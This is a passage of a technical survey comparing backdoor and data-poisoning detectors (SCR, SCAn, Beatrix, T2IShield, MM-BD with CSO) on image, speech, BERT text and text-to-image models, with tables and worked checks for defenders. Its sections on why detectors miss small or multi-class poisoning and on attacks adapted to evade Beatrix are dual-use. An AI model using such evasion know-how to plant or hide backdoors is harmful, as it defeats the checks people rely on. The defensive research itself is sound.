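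Beatrix usually flagged between 3% and 6% of clean samples. The exception was BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, where it caught nearly all the poison but also flagged 51.5% of the clean samples. Its results are weaker here than in the original evaluation by Ma and colleagues, who report that it caught 89.9% of WaNet inputs on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate. In this test, it caught 58.4% at a 4.6% rate. Ma and colleagues scored inputs to a trained model, while Yang and colleagues scored training images, and the attack settings in the two evaluations may also have differed.

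The next table compares all nine detectors. The first three columns give the average percentages of poisoned and clean samples flagged, and the last gives the percentage of TaCT samples caught on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 99.8, 100, 100 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 | 91.8, 85.2, 89.0 |
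| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 | 91.0, 17.6, 79.0 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 | 46.5, 3.2, 35.0 |
| Confusion Training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 82.7, 95.2, 99.5 |
| PSBD | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 | 98.2, 2.8, 9.0 |
| AGPD | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 | 95.2, 0, 98.0 |
| FLARE | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 | 88.1, 0, 0 |
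| SCAn | 40.0 / 0 | 65.9 / 0 | 65.7 / 0 | missed on all three |

SPECTRE's figures all depend on knowing the target class and the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender would not know. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, which makes clean samples hard to fit while the backdoor remains easy to learn. It was the most dependable method on TaCT after SCR, but it failed completely on several other attacks. PSBD looks for predictions that shift when parts of the network are switched off at random. FLARE combines activations from several layers. AGPD uses the directions of activation gradients, and its 98.0% detection rate on Tiny ImageNet came with a false positive rate of 36%.

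SAM-Beatrix trains the model with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and then applies Beatrix. The training is meant to strengthen the activations related to the backdoor. It raised the average detection rate on every dataset, most of all on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-10 it caught fewer poisoned samples than ordinary Beatrix in four of the twelve attacks, and the rate for FTrojan fell from 100% to 64.4%. Neither method was consistently better, so a defender who can train the model twice could compare the two.

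### What SCR removes and how the retrained model performs

SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every test, and it flagged no class when Yang and colleagues ran it on the three datasets without poison. However, it misclassified about 20% of the target class's clean images as poisoned on CIFAR-10, and probably a larger share on CIFAR-100. The average false positive rate on CIFAR-100 was 0.43%, which would be more than 40% of the target class's 500 clean images if SCR flagged only that class.

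TaCT also increased the loss of clean images. On CIFAR-10, a false positive rate of 5.94% amounts to about 2,900 clean images, more than half of a class. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR removed about 560 clean images on average. A class has only 500 images, so SCR must have flagged more than one class in some runs.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this matters by retraining the model on the data left after SCR. They also trained models on three other datasets: the original clean data, the data with exactly the poisoned samples removed, and the data with the same number of images removed from each class at random. Each cell gives the results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

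| Training data | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| After SCR | 0.5%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 93.0%, 86.3%, 85.8% |
| Exactly the poison removed | 1.1%, 0.2%, 1.1% | 95.3%, 89.9%, 88.2% |
| Random removal | 93.6%, 66.5%, 59.6% | 92.6%, 74.8%, 67.6% |
| Never poisoned | – | 92.8%, 87.0%, 82.0% |

SCR therefore removed the backdoor almost completely. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the model trained on clean data, but accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 points lower than after exact removal. Small differences in that column are unreliable, because CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and Tiny ImageNet only 50. This probably explains why target-class accuracy appears higher after exact removal than after training on data that never contained poison. The experiment retrained models only after SCR, not after the other detectors, so it does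 not show whether catching 90% of the poison is enough in practice.

### Speech, text and text-to-image models

Ma and colleagues also tested Beatrix on a network that recognizes ten spoken words, using a 0.05-second noise as the trigger. Beatrix identified the poisoned class but detected only 77.5% of triggered recordings at a 5% false positive rate, compared with over 99.9% of traffic-sign images that had artificial reflections as the trigger.

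The text tests of Beatrix used a BERT language model trained to recognize toxic comments. One attack replaced letters with lookalike characters, and the other added a sentence written by a language model. Beatrix caught 89.8% of the comments with lookalike characters and 75.2% of those with an added sentence, at a 5% false positive rate. These rates are for individual comments, because the model had only two classes, too few for a comparison between classes. Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on images.

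Text-to-image models require a different test because they have no classes. In a backdoored model, a trigger word or character in the prompt produces an image of something the attacker chose. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the image. Normally the maps differ from word to word, but a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own.

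They turned this observation into two tests. The simpler one measures how much a prompt's maps differ from their average and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The second reduces each map to 20 numbers and calculates the covariance matrix of the maps. A linear discriminant, trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 backdoored prompts, then uses this matrix to classify the prompt as clean or backdoored. SCAn, by contrast, uses a covariance to measure distances between samples.

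| Attack | F1, simple threshold | F1, covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (lookalike characters, planted in the text encoder) | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| VillanDiffusion (words, planted in the image generator) | 78.0% | 86.9% |

These rates were measured on prompts, half of them backdoored with triggers that did not appear in training. On VillanDiffusion, the covariance test wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the clean prompts, and the threshold wrongly flagged about half. The covariance test also needs examples of backdoored prompts, which a defender facing an unknown attack may not have. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on the other, its F1 was about 79% in both directions.

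### Running times

For checking inputs one at a time, Ma and colleagues measured the following average times per GTSRB image on one RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Beatrix, four orders | 0.000035 seconds |
| STRIP | 0.04 seconds |
| SentiNet | 0.11 seconds |
| SCAn | 13.58 seconds |

STRIP overlays the input on other images, and SentiNet pastes the input's most influential region onto them. SCAn is slow because it updates the split of a whole class for every new image, so checking 4,000 images would take about 15 hours. The figure for Beatrix excludes computing the medians and MADs, which the defender does only once.

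SCAn is much more practical than SCR or SAM-Beatrix for checking a complete training set, because it splits each class only once. SCR has to find a separate set of weights for every image, and SAM-Beatrix requires a training method that calculates two gradients per step instead of one. To look for a trigger that evades SCAn, Tang and colleagues repeatedly trained a GTSRB model and ran the test on it, for up to 10,000 rounds in a month on two GPUs. Each round took roughly four minutes.

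For text-to-image models on an RTX 4090, the simple threshold took 9 milliseconds per prompt and the covariance test took 12. On an older card, the covariance test took 36 milliseconds, compared with 14 seconds to generate the image.

### Choosing a method

For a training set with 30 clean images per class, SCR has the best results, especially if the trigger may be source-specific. Those results come from SCR's own developers, so running SCAn as well is a sensible check if the defender has at least 1,000 clean images. SCAn's false alarms were rare in most tests, so a class it flags is worth inspecting, but a clean result is weak evidence if the attacker may have planted only a small group of poisoned images. For a deployed model, Beatrix has the most evidence on sample-specific triggers, and TED++ is the better choice for source-specific ones.

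| Trigger | Method | Clean data | Result | Counts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-agnostic | SCAn | 1,000 images | 0% false positives at 95% detection, GTSRB | classes | Tang and colleagues |
| Source-agnostic, heavy poisoning | SCAn | 10 per class | F1 99.6%, CIFAR-10 | samples | Aseervatham and colleagues |
| Source-agnostic, heavy poisoning | VBD | none | F1 99.3%, CIFAR-10 | samples | Aseervatham and colleagues |
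| Source-specific | SCAn | 1,000 images | 0.15% false positives at 95% detection, GTSRB | classes | Tang and colleagues |
| Source-specific | SCAn | 30 per class | missed on three datasets | classes | Yang and colleagues |
| Source-specific | Beatrix | 30 per class | 3% to 47% caught | samples | Yang and colleagues |
| Source-specific | SCR | 30 per class | 99.8% to 100% caught | samples | Yang and colleagues |
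| Source-specific | TED++ | 5 per class | AUROC 1.00 on CIFAR-10, 0.92 on GTSRB | samples | Le and colleagues |
| Sample-specific, generator | Beatrix | 30 per class | F1 91.1%, GTSRB | classes | Ma and colleagues |
| Sample-specific, steganography | SCR | 30 per class | 99.9% to 100% caught | samples | Yang and colleagues |
| Words or characters in image prompts | T2IShield, covariance | 3,000 clean and 3,000 backdoored prompts | average F1 88.9% | prompts | Wang and colleagues |

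## False alarms, missed classes and how to find their cause

A flagged class may be a false alarm, so the defender first has to rule out causes other than poisoning. False alarms are easier to investigate than missed classes, because the defender knows which class to examine. When the test flags no class, the defender has to work out what it could have missed.

### Classes that are naturally mixed

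A clean class can form two groups of feature vectors if it contains two kinds of image. Tang and colleagues found that MegaFace classes with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes but well below the poisoned ones, though the margin may not hold elsewhere. For a given distance between two groups, SCAn's score is highest when they are equal in size, and natural groups are often large. For example, a clean "warning sign" class with 500 images of each of two designs, and a distance of 4 between the two groups, would score about 4,070, compared with 965 for the earlier class with 50 poisoned images at the same distance.

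The class's clean reference images can reveal a natural mixture. The defender places them along the direction SCAn found and counts how many fall in the suspect group. References should fall in a natural group about as often as the training images do, but none should fall in a group of poisoned images if the split is accurate. With 30 references, a natural group that makes up 10% of the class would be absent from the references by chance 4% of the time, but one that makes up 5% would be absent 21% of the time. Ruling out the smaller group with similar confidence takes about 60 references.

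This check is less useful when the split is poor. In the example with 50 poisoned images at a distance of 4, the suspect group also contained 27% of the clean images, so about eight of 30 references would be assigned to it even though the class was poisoned.

If the groups are natural, the defender can treat them as separate classes and test each one for a further split. For SCR, the defender can add references until they cover both groups. Yang and colleagues warn that ordinary variation can also produce a shift shared by many images, and a natural group with no references could have this effect. To learn how a detector reacts to mixed classes, a defender can repeat an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who merged handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class before poisoning it.

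Deleting a natural group can damage a model even when the overall false positive rate is low. If 45 of the 900 images in the warning class show road dips, deleting those 45 removes only 0.1% of GTSRB, but the model loses every example of that sign. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* therefore recommends measuring false positives separately for each legitimate subgroup.

### Classes of unequal size

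If the largest classes have the highest SCAn scores, size may be the cause, because the score grows with the number of images unless the program corrects for it. Beatrix can give a small clean class a high score by chance. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, it flags about ten images in a clean class of 200, and the class's score then depends on how those ten compare with the rest.

Lin and colleagues explain that large classes dominate any estimate or threshold that all classes share, while small classes give noisy estimates. They tested SCALE-UP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied, on handwritten digits. It wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean images when the largest class was twice the size of the small ones, and 84.3% when it was 100 times the size. At 200 times, it flagged almost no images, clean or poisoned.

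Unequal class sizes can also change the model itself. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a detector that needs no training data. For each class, it searches for an input that the model assigns to that class by the widest margin, and it treats an unusually wide margin as evidence of a backdoor. A clean model trained on unequal classes can be overconfident about one of them, which causes a false alarm. According to the paper, developers commonly avoid this by sampling small classes more often during training. In the paper's control experiment, which used a poisoned training set with 4,000 images in every class, the target class still had an abnormally wide margin, so unequal class sizes did not cause it.

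Balanced sampling during training doesn't remove the effect of class size on SCAn's scores, because they depend on how many images SCAn analyses. A defender can check for this effect by drawing the same number of images from each class, repeating the test several times and seeing whether the same class stands out. But smaller samples contain fewer poisoned images, so a class that no longer stands out may still be poisoned. If a class of 2,000 images has 100 poisoned ones, a sample of 250 will contain only about 12. Comparing each full class with simulated clean classes of the same size avoids this problem.

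### Classes with strong features of their own

A detector can mistake the distinctive features of an easily recognized class for a trigger. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) study this problem in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, for defenders who have only a trained model and a few clean images. They point out that the target class's score comes from both the trigger and the class's own features, while any other class's score comes only from its own features. A clean class with strong features can therefore score as high as the target class. The detector may then raise a false alarm, or miss the target class because its score doesn't stand out.

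The proposed remedy, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), suppresses a class's own features before measuring its score. Suppose a linear model gives a clean class the weights (5, 0, 0) and the target class the weights (0, 3, 2), where only the third feature responds to the trigger. For inputs of length 1, the highest possible scores are the lengths of these vectors, 5 and about 3.6, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If each class is scored only on inputs perpendicular to its own features, the highest scores become 0 and 2, and only the target class stands out.

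In a neural network, CSO works as follows:

1. For each class, learn a mask that keeps the features the model needs to recognize the class's clean images and removes the rest.
2. Run the detector's usual search for a suspicious input.
3. During the search, penalize inputs whose features resemble the masked features of the class's clean images.

The table compares MM-BD with and without CSO, using ten clean images per class. It gives the percentage of correct verdicts over 50 trials, with five searches for each of ten models. For a backdoored model, a correct verdict had to include the right target class.

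| Models | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 96% |
| Clean, GTSRB | 76% | 86% |
| Clean, 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet | 78% | 88% |
| 50 poisoned images from one source class, CIFAR-10 | 66% | 96% |
| The same with 50 cover samples | 40% | 70% |

CSO reduced both kinds of error, but it still raised false alarms in 14% of the trials on clean GTSRB models. CSO depends on the trigger producing features unlike those of the target class. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the similarity between the features of triggered images and those of the target class was 0.32 in a deep layer, compared with 0.56 among clean images of the class. For a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels, the two values were closer, at 0.63 and 0.73, and CSO found the target in only 36% of trials with a single source class.

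Someone who has the training data can run MM-BD with CSO as a second check, although CSO has not been tested with SCAn, Beatrix or SCR. MM-BD doesn't examine the training images, so unequal numbers of scored images can't directly distort its result. Agreement between MM-BD and SCAn is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two similar tests on the same feature vectors. It isn't conclusive, because the way a model is trained can also widen a margin. *MM-BD* reports a clean model, trained with an additional regularization term, that had an abnormally wide margin for one class and an ordinary test accuracy of 91.42%.

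### Too few poisoned samples

A class with very few poisoned images may have a normal score and be missed. Tang and colleagues' estimated minimum of about 50 triggered images applies to SCAn's online version. For a complete training set, the minimum depends on how far the trigger moves the feature vectors and how much the scores of clean classes vary.

The table gives approximate minimums for a class of 1,000 images with a single feature, when SCAn starts from a random split and uses its usual cut-off. The middle column applies when clean scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. The last column applies when the classes also differ in spread, which raises the standard deviation to 70, as in the earlier example.

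| Distance between the groups | Clean scores vary by 30 | Clean scores vary by 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 poisoned images | 70 poisoned images |
| 10 | 13 poisoned images | 16 poisoned images |

These are best cases. Long feature vectors allow more accidental splits, and a small clean set gives a poor covariance estimate. When Yang and colleagues tested SCAn with 30 clean images per class, it missed a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 even though the attacker had planted 500 images.

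An attacker may need far fewer than that. Yang, Miller and Kesidis looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked. They found that 50 patched images from one source class were enough for a 92.2% success rate on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 4, adding 50 such images to a class of 5,000 would give a $J^*$ of only about 4, even if clean scores differed only by chance, so SCAn would miss the class.

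Published detection rates can be too optimistic for attacks that poison only a small share of the training set. UNICORN, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, had a reported detection rate of 95% when 5% of the training set was poisoned, but it found only 54% of the backdoors when 0.1% was poisoned.

Defenders can find the smallest group of poisoned images the test detects in their own data by planting groups of different sizes. If that size is too large, they can collect more clean images, shorten the feature vectors or start SCAn's search from the most extreme images. They can also run a test that scores individual samples.

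### A poor or contaminated clean set

The defender can often detect an unreliable clean set by splitting the clean images in half, repeating the whole analysis with each half and comparing the class rankings. If the top class changes, the clean set is probably too small. With half the data, SCAn's covariance matrix may be impossible to invert, in which case the comparison needs fewer features.

Having very few clean images can cause false alarms as well as missed classes. With one clean image per class, MM-BD with CSO wrongly flagged 30% of clean CIFAR-10 models. The rate fell to 8% with five images per class and 4% with ten.

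Clean reference images can also differ from the training images because they come from a different source. If they were taken with another camera, every class may appear to have shifted in the same direction. When all scores rise by about the same amount, the median rises with them, so comparing classes removes most of the effect. Detection can still go wrong if the camera affects some classes more than others, or if the added variation hides a weak trigger. Comparing each class's references with its training images can reveal a shift that all classes share. Collecting references in the same way as the training data avoids the problem.

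Contaminated reference images are harder to detect. SCAn and Beatrix both tolerated contamination in roughly one reference image in six, but an attacker who supplied the references for one class could exceed that share. The best check is to repeat the test with new references for the class from an independent source. If the class is flagged only with the new references, the old ones may contain the trigger.

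Mislabelled references do less harm, at least to CSO. When Yang, Miller and Kesidis gave 30% of the clean images wrong labels, CSO's detection rate fell from 96% to 90% for the patch attack and from 70% to 66% for the patch attack with cover samples. Those images carried no trigger, so the result doesn't show how well CSO tolerates contaminated references.

### Many poisoned classes at once

With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when an attack targeted eight classes. It needed clean data equal to 18% of the training set to handle an attack on 21 of the 43 classes in GTSRB. More clean data can't help once half the classes are poisoned, because the median then no longer represents a clean class.

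A model with ten classes shows why. Suppose the nine clean classes have SCAn scores of 595, 610, 620, 630, 635, 640, 650, 660 and 675, and the poisoned class scores 965. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, at 637.5. The distances from the median, in order, are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 22.5, 27.5, 37.5, 42.5 and 327.5, so the MAD is 20. The index of the poisoned class is

$$J^* = \frac{965-637.5}{1.4826 \times 20} = 11.0,$$

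which is above the cut-off of 7.39. The highest index of any clean class is 1.4.

Now suppose five classes are poisoned. The clean classes score 595, 620, 635, 650 and 675, and the poisoned ones 940, 950, 965, 980 and 990. The median is 807.5, in the gap between the two sets, and the MAD is 165. For the highest-scoring poisoned class,

$$J^* = \frac{990-807.5}{1.4826 \times 165} = 0.75.$$

SCAn flags no classes, and the clean class with a score of 595 has a higher index, 0.87, than any poisoned class. A stronger trigger wouldn't help. If all five poisoned classes scored about 4,750, every score would be about 2,000 from the median, so the MAD would also be about 2,000. Every index would then be close to $1/1.4826$, or 0.67.

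The test can fail well before half the classes are poisoned. The next table adds poisoned classes one at a time, with the same scores.

| Poisoned classes | Median | MAD | $J^*$ of the poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637.5 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 637.5 | 22.5 | 9.8 to 10.3 |
| 3 | 642.5 | 32.5 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 662.5 | 60 | 3.2 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 807.5 | 165 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

When three classes are poisoned, all three fall just below the cut-off, though they score almost 300 points above any clean class. Each added poisoned class increases the MAD, and from the third onwards it also raises the median.

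The same calculation explains why SCAn needed so much clean data for 21 poisoned classes. If all 21 score higher than the 22 clean ones, the median is the highest clean score, and the MAD is the range from the lowest clean score to the highest. SCAn then flags a poisoned class only if its score exceeds the highest clean score by about 11 times that range. More clean data can narrow the range by improving the covariance estimate. If well over half the classes are poisoned, the median is a poisoned class's score, and SCAn may flag the clean classes because it ignores whether a score is above or below the median.

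A defender should look at the raw scores as well as the index. In the example with five poisoned classes, the gap between 675 and 940 is obvious in a sorted list. If every class is poisoned, there may be no gap, and the defender needs something from outside the training set for comparison.

This comparison is possible because Beatrix calculates its raw statistic, $R_t$, from a class's own images and clean references. Poison in other classes doesn't directly change $R_t$, only the median and MAD that Beatrix uses to convert it into an index.

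Ma and colleagues tested this by attacking every class with a trigger that made the model assign each image to the class after its own. The index no longer worked, but most values of $R_t$ were much higher than those of clean classes in a model with only one poisoned class. They found the same with eight triggers aimed at different classes of CIFAR-10. The raw values are comparable only if both models use the same architecture, layer and kernel width, so the defender needs a similar model with classes known to be clean. For SCAn, the defender can use simulated clean classes for the comparison.

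An attack on many classes may also reduce the model's accuracy. When attackers targeted more than half the classes of ILSVRC2012, accuracy on clean images fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. Defenders can notice the drop in accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect from clean data.

Attackers who know which test a defender uses can also weaken it. When Ma and colleagues tried this against Beatrix on CIFAR-10, the attack that defeated Beatrix cut the model's accuracy on clean images from about 94% to 69.5%.

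### Checks before acting on a flagged class

The following checks start with the test itself and end with the suspect images. The first also helps when the test has flagged nothing.

1. **Plant test poison.** Copy the training set, choose a class that the test did not flag, and add images from another class with a simple patch and the wrong label. Add cover samples too if the real trigger might be source-specific. Then retrain, confirm that the patch works on new images and run the test. If the test misses a working backdoor, its failure to flag other classes means little. Both older tests missed a working backdoor in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tamang. With only ten classes, plant poison in one class at a time, because each extra poisoned class makes the others harder to flag.

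2. **Try a second layer.** Recalculate the clean statistics for that layer and repeat the test. A class that stands out in two layers is less likely to be an accident of one set of features. Failing to stand out in an earlier layer doesn't clear it, because the trigger may have less effect there. MM-BD with CSO found 96% of patch backdoors using the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 but 74% using the ninth.

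3. **Train the model again from a different random start.** Tamang trained five models on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data. Activation clustering flagged nothing in three of them, but 1,731 images in the fourth and 1,499 in the fifth. Tamang doesn't explain the difference, but each number would fit a single class of 5,000 images whose smaller cluster fell below the 35% limit. A false alarm of this kind may disappear in a second run. A natural mixture will probably reappear, so a repeated flag doesn't prove that the class is poisoned.

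4. **Inspect the suspect group.** Sort the images by their position along the suspicious direction and start with the most extreme. Mix in ordinary images from the class without telling the person who inspects them which are which. Even if the trigger is invisible, a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is easy to spot. Check where the images came from too, since a group that came mostly from one contributor is more suspicious than one from many. In a clean-label attack, both the images and their labels can look correct, so finding nothing unusual doesn't clear the class.

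5. **Retrain without the suspect group.** Ask the new model to classify the removed images. If it calls most of them stop signs, the speed-limit labels were probably wrong. If it still calls them speed limits, they may be legitimate, or they may come from a clean-label attack. For comparison, train another model after removing the same number of images from the class at random. If accuracy on the class's clean references falls much further without the suspect group than after random removal, the group probably contained legitimate images that the model needs. The defender should then restore them and remove only those that the inspection showed to be mislabelled or altered.
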